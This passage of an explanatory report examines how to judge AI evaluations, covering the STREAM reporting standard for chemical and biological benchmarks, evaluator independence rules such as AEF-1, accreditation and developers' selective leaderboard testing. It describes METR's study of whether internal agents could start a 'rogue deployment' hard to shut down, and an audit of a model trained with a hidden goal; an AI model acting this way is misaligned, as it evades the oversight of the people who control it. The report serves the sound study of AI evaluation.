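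To see whether a different group would have answered differently, the organisers put the first-round questions to 72 people who had written about predatory journals. The two groups reached the same result on 30 of 35 questions. But 80% of the invited group thought it was very important that a journal didn't mention a Creative Commons licence, a standard permission to reuse an article, compared with 43% of the writers. Cukier and colleagues suggest that the publishers and editors in the invited group knew more about licences.

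Only the invited group voted in later rounds. Of its 45 members, 24 were in Canada, four in South Africa and one in India, although Beall's mistaken listings had particularly affected journals from poorer countries.

The definition that emerged calls predatory journals and publishers "entities that prioritize self-interest at the expense of scholarship". It then gives four characteristics, joined by "and/or":

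- False or misleading information, such as a fake impact factor.
- Departures from best practice in editing and publishing, such as having no policy on retractions.
- Lack of transparency, for example about fees.
- Aggressive and indiscriminate solicitation, such as repeated emails to researchers in unrelated fields.

The "and/or" leaves open how many of these a journal must show. *Checklists to detect potential predatory biomedical journals* adds that predatory journals needn't meet every criterion, or meet each to the same degree. Two librarians could therefore disagree about whether the same struggling journal fits the definition. Grudniewicz and colleagues left out intent to deceive because outsiders can't easily assess it, but the definition still begins with self-interest, a motive that is about as hard to observe.

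The group also left out the quality of peer review, which Grudniewicz and colleagues call its most controversial decision. They considered peer review impossible to assess at present because many honest journals don't publish their reviewers' comments. EASE, an association of science editors, called the omission surprising in *Another step towards defining predatory journals* (2019). It also pointed out that the transparency criterion can require a journal to provide evidence of its review process. Dobusch, Heimstädt and colleagues (2020) replied in a letter to *Nature* titled *Defining predatory journals: no peer review, no point*.

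Bohannon's fake paper shows that outsiders can test peer review if they are willing to deceive editors and wait for an answer. Doing this regularly for thousands of journals would be impractical, so the group had a reason to leave peer review out of its definition. But the lack of real peer review is the main complaint about predatory journals.

Not everyone adopted the definition. The 2022 paper *Unsolicited solicitations* still stated that predatory journals had no standard definition. In 2024, *A Qualitative Study Assessing the Management of Predatory Journals* reported no global consensus on how to manage them.

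### STREAM, a standard for reports on dangerous capabilities

Several groups have proposed reporting standards for AI evaluations, though none is as well established as CONSORT. One of the most detailed is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025), which covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It names CONSORT as a precedent.

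STREAM has eight authors, including two from METR, two from SecureBio and two from GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance. The three lead authors separately extended a checklist that Luca Righetti of GovAI had written, then merged their versions. They asked 23 outside experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies for comments. Five people used a near-final draft to score two real reports, which helped the authors find unclear wording.

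The process was more consultation than consensus, since McCaslin and colleagues made the final decisions themselves. They don't describe a vote, a threshold for agreement or a record of dissent, so readers can't tell which criteria the 23 experts supported.

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Number of criteria | What a report should explain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test concerns, which scores would be worrying, and a sample question |
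| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The version of the model, the safeguards in place, and how testers drew out its ability |
| Model performance | 3 | Scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts did, or why there is no human comparison and what replaces it |
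| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, how long staff had to consider the results, and any disagreements |

These 28 criteria cover most of what a careful reader would ask about a test. The main omission is contamination, meaning the possibility that the model saw the answers in training.

Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and further requirements for a full point. One criterion applies when people grade open-ended answers:

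- A report that says only that experts graded the answers gets nothing, because readers can't tell whether the experts agreed.
- A report that adds that agreement was high gets half a point.
- A report that gives a suitable statistic, such as a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81, gets the full point. It should also mention any disagreements that could change the conclusion.

The developer's own report must include the information, even if the people who made the benchmark have published it elsewhere. A developer may leave out hazardous details without losing credit if it shows them to an independent body, such as AISI, which then vouches for them in the report. McCaslin and colleagues think a report gives too little information for independent scrutiny unless it fully meets every applicable criterion.

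### How three companies' reports scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied STREAM to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published before STREAM existed.

For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately and wrote down their reasons. Only one analyst initially scored Google's report, for lack of time. All three researchers then reviewed every score together and settled a few remaining disagreements by majority vote. They sent the scores to the companies' safety teams and invited objections before finalising them.

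| Model | Test | Criteria met at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI's o3 | Long-form Biorisk Questions | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | The test with the most complete report | 11 of 23 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | The tests with the most complete reports | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some criteria apply only to certain kinds of test. Of the 23 criteria overall, at least one company met each of 16 in part or in full, and no company met any of the other seven. None of the reports gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion.

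Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could fill some of the gaps by copying one another. All three used a version of SecureBio's virology test. Only Google gave confidence intervals, but it left out scores for human experts, which the other two gave.

The virology test also shows how much the answer format can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59%, the same as its older model o1, on questions with a single right answer. SecureBio later ran a harder version that required picking every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. OpenAI had stated its format, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method, so the example is a better reason to explain a test's limits than to criticize OpenAI.

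Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. But on one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version than the model.

Reed and colleagues acknowledge that scoring "unavoidably required some subjective judgement" and that reasonable people could disagree with some of their verdicts. Their paper doesn't report how often the two analysts agreed before discussing their scores, although under STREAM, developers that use human graders are expected to report this. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so their study can't show whether outsiders would reach the same verdicts. Someone could test this by giving the same reports to several people who had no part in STREAM and publishing their inter-rater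 agreement.

The scores are weak evidence of how the companies compare today. They cover one report from each company, all from spring 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models.

### Competing formats

Audit Cards, which Staufer, Yang and colleagues proposed in 2025, describe the circumstances of an evaluation. According to McCaslin and colleagues, these circumstances include the evaluators' access to computing power and data, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. This information would help readers judge hurried work, such as SecureBio's assessment of Astra.

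*EvalCards* (2025) proposes another format and applies it to Google's Gemini Flash 2.0. Google's documentation listed the languages it had trained the model to work in but didn't state whether anyone had tested the model in them. The announcement mentioned an internal safety review without giving the evidence readers would need to assess the model's safety. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a separate project, collects published results from many sources and scores how complete the reporting is. Evaluators have also written rules for themselves, such as AEF-1, which SecureBio follows in all its assessments.

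Government institutes have agreed on broader principles. In February 2026, MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* reported that an international network of institutes supported reproducibility and transparency but was still discussing what information to share. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, on the Canadian government's website, advises evaluators to state the purpose of a test, document the method, specify the system and report uncertainty. Few evaluators would object to this advice, but it leaves them more room for interpretation than STREAM does.

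Abdu and Jacobs point out that voluntary standards may have little effect when too many compete. A developer can then pick the format its report already satisfies.

### A complete report of a bad test

A developer could report that its graders agreed with a kappa of 0.05, which is barely better than chance, and still earn a full point under STREAM. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet STREAM even if its evaluations are badly flawed, and say that nobody should use the standard to judge whether a model is safe. *Evaluation Cards* warns that developers may present a high score for completeness as proof of good testing.

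The usual reply is that disclosure lets readers find the flaw, which is true for readers who know what kappa means. They can ignore a result with a kappa of 0.05, whereas a report that left the figure out might look more convincing. For everyone else, a single score for completeness could make things worse by hiding the bad figure behind a good total.

Developers may also learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion without telling readers much. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, they ask whether anyone independent checked the answer key, rather than whether the report describes how the test was developed. But some criteria apply only in certain circumstances, and McCaslin and colleagues concede that outsiders often can't tell when a developer has wrongly skipped one. Predatory journals adapted in a similar way. Grudniewicz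 and colleagues report that some got onto approved lists, and that others falsely claimed to follow best practice. Experts can revise criteria as people learn to game them, but each revision makes scores harder to compare over time.

Another objection is that experts can agree on a method that doesn't work, as Cortes and Lawrence pointed out about conference committees. Cukier and colleagues describe the Delphi method as especially useful when exact knowledge isn't available, but that is also when experts may well share an untested belief.

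This objection is stronger for some questions than for others. Experts can reasonably settle by agreement what a report should contain, because they know what they need in order to check it. But their agreement can't establish whether a high score on a virology test means that a model would help someone grow a virus. That requires experiments in which people attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model. Researchers can also test a reporting standard, as they did for CONSORT, by comparing reports from organisations that use it with reports from those that don't.

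### Whose interests a standard serves

Abdu and Jacobs are mainly concerned with evaluations that companies treat as standards. In other industries, experts usually agree on a standard first, and testers then check products against it. Abdu and Jacobs argue that AI companies often release a test without much consultation, and the score then replaces agreement about what counts as safe. OpenAI, for example, describes itself as a leader in safety and cites its work on child safety, bias and elections. These subjects involve moral and political questions on which AI researchers have no special authority.

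Companies could also capture consensus criteria, as Abdu and Jacobs say they have done with standards in other industries. Some pressed for complicated rules that smaller competitors would struggle to follow. Others funded the research that standards committees relied on, or influenced who sat on the committees. From around the 1980s, small groups of firms also wrote standards among themselves, which was faster but left out other interests.

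Companies' interests affected STREAM as well. It aimed not to give company safety teams much extra work or make them reveal proprietary methods, and it changed or removed criteria that the people consulted considered sensitive. These concessions were sensible if the goal was for companies to use the standard. The 23 experts included people from civil society, but they were chosen for their technical experience, not to represent the public. Evaluators also had something to gain, because METR and SecureBio both assess companies' models and the rule on hazardous details gives companies a reason to bring in independent bodies.

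Abdu and Jacobs want governments to ensure that agreed standards come before evaluations and that the public has a voice in both. They think the process would still be political, since any standard involves decisions about whose safety matters and which harms to measure. A published procedure would at least let outsiders see who made those decisions and object to them.

### A proposal for NeurIPS to lead

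Bommasani, who also co-wrote STREAM, wants NeurIPS to organise scientific consensus on AI policy. Researchers already produce plenty of evidence, and the *International AI Safety Report* summarises it, but Bommasani found no established process for helping scientists agree on what the evidence means for policy. The United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI after Bommasani wrote the proposal.

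One of the two topics Bommasani suggests is which evaluations to use. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, but experts haven't agreed on what those methods are. NeurIPS could help experts work out which tests measure what they are supposed to, how much they cost, and which dangers have no good test yet. The other topic is where to set the thresholds, such as the amount of computing power used in training, that determine which developers a law covers.

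Bommasani proposes starting with cheap trials. NeurIPS could set up a working group that meets throughout the year, or run a special track for papers that survey experts or try to resolve conflicting evidence. It could also hold a debate at the conference and survey researchers before and after.

Some researchers would object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already accepts policy papers, and that its peer review already influences what people consider credible. Others would say that AI researchers disagree too much, since some expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027 while others think it will be important but fairly normal. Bommasani points out that climate scientists also disagreed strongly at first, and that people with different forecasts can still agree on what to measure.

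In NeurIPS's experiments with duplicate committees, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, which gives some reason to doubt that experts would agree. But taste matters more in choosing conference papers than in judging whether a test is sound, so groups that spent a year judging one test might agree more often.

A more serious difficulty is that NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for money, and many attendees work in it. Bommasani thinks NeurIPS can handle this in much the same way as conflicts of interest in peer review. But when the question is which tests AI companies should have to pass, it would be much harder to replace the large share of the field's experts who work for them than to replace a reviewer who has worked with a paper's author.

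Consensus can also leave out unlikely but very serious risks. Critics of the IPCC say its reports focus on expected outcomes that scientists can quantify, and so play down extreme possibilities. Bommasani acknowledges this concern and notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. Publishing dissent would help, because if 80% of a panel approved a test for dangerous capabilities, a minister would also need to know what the other 20% thought the test could miss.

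## Checking the evaluator: independence rules and accreditation

A report can meet every criterion that experts have agreed on and still describe a test that almost no reader could repeat, because the model may not be on sale yet and the developer may keep the most informative records secret. Readers then have to rely on the evaluator's judgement, so they have good reason to find out who the evaluator is. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in autumn 2026, it conceded that redactions left the public relying on METR's judgement more than is ideal, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported.

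Other industries have long dealt with this problem by checking the inspectors. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person. More than 20 business owners then founded an association to inspect boilers. It became the first TÜV, part of a German system of inspection companies that now also covers cars and medical devices. Brewery workers today don't need to understand a boiler if they know that a recognised inspector has passed it.

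An evaluator needs competence, access and independence, and strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another. A university group with its own funding may be skilled and independent, but if it can use only the public version of a model, it can't find out how the model behaves without its safeguards. The developer's own testers have full access but aren't independent. A big accountancy firm could have full access and no stake in the result, but lack the expertise to tell a good scaffold from a bad one.

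### The AI Evaluator Forum and AEF-1

Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organisations, including METR, SecureBio and the Center for Democracy & Technology. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, founded and chairs it. The Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations in about 19 pages, including a checklist. Transluce's *Governance* page dates it to 4 December 2025. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says METR staff contributed to the standard, so some of the organisations that follow it also helped to write it.

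Some of its conditions rule an arrangement out. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, for example. Others only require disclosure, such as when a competitor of the developer owns shares in the evaluator. SecureBio has published an account of how it meets the main requirements:

| Subject | What SecureBio does |
|---|---|
| Access | Tests a version as close as possible to the one the company will release, and also requests one without safety filters or safety training. Tells readers if its access was too limited to judge a danger. |
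| Conflicts of interest | Discloses any funding, and accepts none that depends on the result. |
| Autonomy | Chooses the methods, and controls the analysis and the writing of its public reports. |
| Transparency | Lists the tests, tools and settings, and how long it had the model. |
| Sensitive information | Lets developers point out confidential business information in a draft, but not remove unfavourable findings. States whether redactions affect its conclusions. |

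SecureBio has added stricter rules of its own. It shares some test questions with nobody and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest to detect contamination. It also doesn't give companies the answers to its private tests, and it reports only overall scores, so that companies can't train a model on the particular tasks it failed.

The AEF-1 checklist turns the conditions into questions, and the evaluator publishes its answers with its report. One question is whether anyone was employed by the developer or a direct competitor while working on the evaluation. The answers are self-reported, so they aren't an outside check, but publishing them makes a false answer risky because a colleague could expose it.

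In September 2026 the Forum published stronger conditions for "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. More than 200 people signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five:

- Evaluators should have full editorial control. No frontier AI company should own or govern them, or have other significant business with them.
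- Companies should bring in several evaluators and encourage them to publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence. Companies may redact only to protect a few specified interests, within a time limit.
- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering results, and evaluators need funding that would survive such a dispute.
- Evaluators should see what the company's senior risk staff see, apart from customers' data, and speak to employees one to one.

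The letter presents AEF-1 as an example of how to turn such conditions into a standard, and acknowledges that much more work is necessary.

### METR's report on four companies

The letter lists METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* as an early use of AEF-1. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the AI agents they used internally. METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't make it very hard to shut down.

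The companies gave METR unusually good access. Each one provided its most capable internal model and that model's raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). They also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored their agents.

Unlike OpenAI under the contract for GPT-5.6 Sol, the four companies had no right to approve the public report, though they could remove or anonymise any of their own confidential information. They received a draft one week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response.

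METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. In its summary, METR says that no other redacted information was important to those conclusions. Readers can't test this, but it commits METR to a specific claim that a company employee could contradict.

The weakest condition was that any company could leave the project silently before approving the use of its information. Readers therefore can't rule out that a fifth company took part, disliked what METR found and withdrew. Even if none did, the option gave METR a reason to avoid upsetting the four that stayed. METR acknowledges that it needs good working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the silent-exit condition and how hard it argued against redactions.

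METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Dropping a claim that can't be defended is good practice, no matter whom it would embarrass. METR's decision to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies was worse for readers, because a regulator with few staff would want to know which company to visit first.

METR stands by its conclusions and disclosed all of these compromises itself, which an evaluator trying to deceive readers would be unlikely to do. But the disclosure doesn't remove the pressure, and METR wrote that the project was not designed to hold companies robustly to account.

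### Who pays the evaluators

Evaluators disagree about whether to take money from the companies they test. METR relies mainly on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It names many of its donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It doesn't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

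METR used to be less strict. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an earlier post, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, that METR was open to donations from some individual employees of AI companies, but not from senior decision-makers, and that such gifts had to make up less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of METR's conflicting incentives, and the present ban removes that conflict.

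As in Barnes's other example, AI companies still let METR use their models for free, both for evaluations and for its other research. METR calls the amount significant but doesn't give its value in its account of its funding. Publishing the value would help readers judge how much METR would lose if a company ended this free access.

Apollo Research takes the opposite approach and generally charges companies the market rate. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work, as in established industries. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and it takes no grants or investments from the companies it tests. It also keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation, which is stricter than only requiring them to disclose the interest. SecureBio falls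 between the two, since it asks some companies to cover its costs and takes nothing from others.

Fees are easier to trace than donors' interests. An evaluator that earned half its income from one developer could publish that figure, and readers would know how to interpret it.

### Bak-Coleman's critiques

Joe Bak-Coleman, a scientist who studies collective behaviour, thinks those interests undermine the Forum's claim to independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published on 28 November, traces the connections between AI companies, charities and the Forum's members. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, many linked to effective altruism. The charities fund organisations that describe themselves as independent evaluators, and staff move between the companies, the charities and these organisations.

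Page Hedley, for example, runs Guidelight, a member of the Forum. Hedley previously worked as a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, at a research centre with effective altruist funding, and at Longview Philanthropy, which also helps fund METR. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce.

Bak-Coleman then applies a test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. The test is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if every detail of the potential conflict were published. Bak-Coleman suggests imagining that the companies were BP and Shell, and that a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid the inspectors. Many people would trust those inspectors less, even if no oil company had ever contacted them.

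People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman replied on 3 December with a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which argues that the standard is full of loopholes. It opens with an invented evaluator, Andy, who helped found an AI company with his sister, gave her his shares and left to start an evaluation organisation. Their father invests in the company, and his charity funds Andy's organisation. While Andy is testing the company's model, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this.

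The most obvious gap is the word "simultaneously" in the question about employment, which lets someone who left the developer last month truthfully answer no. Scientific journals also count past interests. *PNAS* counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission, and the disclosure form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors covers 36 months.

Bak-Coleman gives two real cases. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR in 2025 and worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his earlier job at OpenAI. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion and contributed to the system card for its model GPT-4o, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated that model. Neither case shows that anyone softened a finding. But under the *PNAS* rule, readers would have learned about Cunningham's earlier job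 from the disclosures.

Job offers are a sharper problem because the person has something to gain from the evaluation in progress. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the autumn assessment of that company, and METR still correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR did tell readers about the discussions in the disclosures section of its report, which is Bak-Coleman's source. The code of conduct for American accountants goes further and requires an auditor who is considering a job with a client to tell the audit firm and stop working on that client's audit.

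AEF-1 also bars a developer from controlling its evaluator but doesn't expressly bar the developer's rivals from doing so. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, an interpretability company, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns the shares, Goodfire would have to disclose them under AEF-1 but could continue the work. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and a rival's stake would be a reason to fear an unfairly harsh report, not a lenient one. By contrast, under American heart specialists' rules for writing treatment guidelines, an expert with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendation.

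The Forum had partly closed this gap before Bak-Coleman wrote. Under its September letter, no frontier AI company could own or govern an embedded evaluator, even one testing a different company. A minority investment like Anthropic's might still be acceptable.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and can't stop an evaluator from going easy on a company in the hope of being invited back.

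Some of the criticism of AEF-1 is unfair. Bak-Coleman contrasts its 19 pages with the medical editors' one-page conflict-of-interest policy, but AEF-1 also covers access, methods and redaction. It includes a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which an honest evaluator could read as covering job offers and former employers. The Cunningham case suggests that specific questions are still necessary, because people tend to disclose only what a form asks about. Questions about the past four years and pending offers would add a few lines.

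### Guilt by association and the evidence from medicine

Defenders of the evaluators could reply that this is guilt by association. Someone who used to work at OpenAI knows where to look for problems there, and a small field that excluded everyone with past ties would lose many of its most capable testers. A shared donor also doesn't change the number of tasks in a test or the accuracy of its grader.

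Medicine offers the best evidence on whether such ties matter. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The industry-sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often as the others, and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). If 50% of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67% of the sponsored ones would.

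On the usual checks, the sponsored studies did about as well as the others on allocation concealment and better on blinding, which means hiding from patients or doctors who is getting which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. Companies can also influence results in ways these checks miss, for example by comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one. A reader who examined only the methods could therefore have missed a real pattern, which is a good reason to check the source too.

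The evidence isn't conclusive. Companies may choose to test drugs that are more likely to work, which would produce more favourable results without any bias. The reviewers rated the evidence on conclusions as low quality and the evidence on effectiveness as moderate quality.

The comparison with the review also fits some evaluators better than others. The studies in the review received money from an industry that wanted a good result, which resembles an evaluator working for a fee. METR's donors are less like that industry. Some may profit if AI companies do well, but many give because they fear AI, and they might prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one. Bak-Coleman's diagrams show that the connections exist, but not in which direction they would bias an evaluation.

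When an evaluator with ties to a developer reports that the developer's model is safe, a reasonable reader would check the choice of tests and the wording of the conclusion more closely. Those ties are no reason to doubt the same evaluator when it reports a serious danger.

### Depending on companies for access

In the essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, Conjecture co-founder Gabriel Alfour raises the more basic objection that evaluators depend on the companies they test. Even an evaluator with no conflicts of interest needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. The developer can cite a report it likes as proof of responsibility, or choose a different evaluator next time if it dislikes the report. A reader commented below the Frontier Risk Report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

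METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, which addresses the concern about money. It has also criticised a company at a sensitive time. In November 2026, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, METR wrote that Anthropic's risk report understated how much the company's progress had accelerated, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An evaluator too afraid of losing access to criticise a company wouldn't have done so then. But one critical report doesn't show whether or how often METR softened others, and METR acknowledges in its own account of the Frontier Risk Report that its relationships influenced what it wrote.

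The terms of access have improved, at least for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic then announced three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
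| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may challenge redactions in public |
| 3 | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to tier 2 |

METR is in tier 3. Six of its people have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems, but they can't see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. SecureBio started in tier 1, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio needs approval to publish, which conflicts with its policy of controlling its own public reports, though Anthropic has said it may expand SecureBio's rights after the review.

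Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes Balesni's account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If staff are afraid, an evaluator will learn less from interviewing them, even if its contract allows the interviews.

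Choosing the evaluator gives a company an advantage even if every candidate is honest, and rules about shareholdings or former jobs would not prevent this. Suppose that five evaluators differ only in how severe they are, and that their estimates of a risk are normally distributed around the right figure with a standard deviation of 10 points. A company that chose one at random would get the right figure on average. If it instead read their earlier reports and picked the most lenient, the estimate would be about 12 points too low on average.

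Hiring several evaluators and publishing their disagreements, as the Forum's letter recommends, would help. So would having someone other than the developer pay or assign them. Koivula and Tlaie favour pooled funding, so that no assessor relies on one client's fees. They cite Arthur Andersen, an accountancy firm that earned millions from consulting for the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and failed to act on signs of fraud. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, points to Euro NCAP, a voluntary scheme that has published crash-test ratings for cars since 1997. Crash testers can buy a car from a dealer, but AI evaluators need the developer to supply any model it hasn't released, and pooled funding wouldn't change that.

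### What accreditation would have to settle

AEF-1 relies on evaluators to describe themselves accurately. Under accreditation, an authorised body would check them and could withdraw their accreditation if they did poor work. Testing laboratories already work this way under an international standard, ISO/IEC 17025. A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water has to show that its method works, state how uncertain its results are, and compare them with other laboratories' results. An assessor can also send a sample with a known amount of lead to check whether the laboratory measures it correctly.

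An accreditor of AI evaluators would need something like the known sample. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but not see its inner workings or training data, failed. An accreditor could use such exercises to test competence if it gave every candidate the same access. Success would show only basic skill, because a goal that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

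Before accrediting anyone, a standards body would also have to define which claims each evaluator is competent to check, since someone who can test a model's knowledge of viruses may know nothing about scheming. The body would have to agree on acceptable methods, the least access that makes a result meaningful, and which ties disqualify an evaluator and which only need to be disclosed. Agreeing on methods would be the hardest part. In a 2025 outline for an international standard on AI testing, NIST proposed an overarching framework that would not prescribe particular methods, because they are changing so fast. That caution is sensible, but without a standard for methods, an accreditor would have little basis for failing an evaluator who uses poor ones.

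The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop on the qualifications and independence that evaluators of the most powerful models should have. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a process that examines both how an organisation built a system and what the system does. They tried it on a company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. Both tools are much simpler to assess than a general-purpose model.

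Another proposal would grade the level of assurance an audit provides instead of grading the evaluator. Its four AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a system, to AAL-4, continuous checking designed to work even if somebody is trying to deceive the auditors. Readers could use these labels to see how deep an audit went, since "independently audited" can otherwise describe either a four-day test over a web connection or an audit by six people working on site at the company.

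The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, has described outside assessment more modestly. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) presents it as a way to confirm safety claims and add expertise "where appropriate". On that view, the company decides when it needs outside assessment. Accreditation alone would leave that decision with the company, because it only determines who may carry out an audit.

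### Audit duties in California and the White House pledge

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A narrower law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, but does not require them to use any.

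In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI evaluators. One sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and the other creates a public registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Newsom also asked a group of experts to make recommendations by November on two larger questions: whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the most powerful developers, and whether it should define an adequate audit.

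A registry makes evaluators easier to find and, depending on what they must disclose, easier to compare. It could also mislead people who take registration for approval, much as readers could mistake a DOAJ listing for proof of careful peer review. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state assembly member who worked on the legislation, pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest.

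Nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes when developers need an outside assessment.

The federal duty is voluntary, because no new regulation enforces the White House pledge that six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. NPR noted that evaluators had no uniform rules and much less power than the companies. The White House announced on 3 December that the companies are to hire their auditors by the end of the month, but that minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027. Such standards also don't define what makes an auditor competent or independent.

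## Does a good name predict a reliable result?

A source's reputation is plausibly a guide to how reliable its next result will be, because a well-known evaluator can afford experienced staff and has more to lose when someone exposes a mistake. People assume this when they pick an auditor from a register or a journal from an approved list. But sources also become well known by being early, rich or easy to quote, and none of these makes a test more accurate.

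### Publishing the best of 27 scores

In early 2025 Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, was probably the most respected AI leaderboard. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model, giving more credit for wins against strong opponents.

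Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data on about 2 million of these contests. They found that a few large developers had privately tested many versions of their models. Meta tested 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. The developer could then choose which version to release, and Arena didn't publish the other versions' scores.

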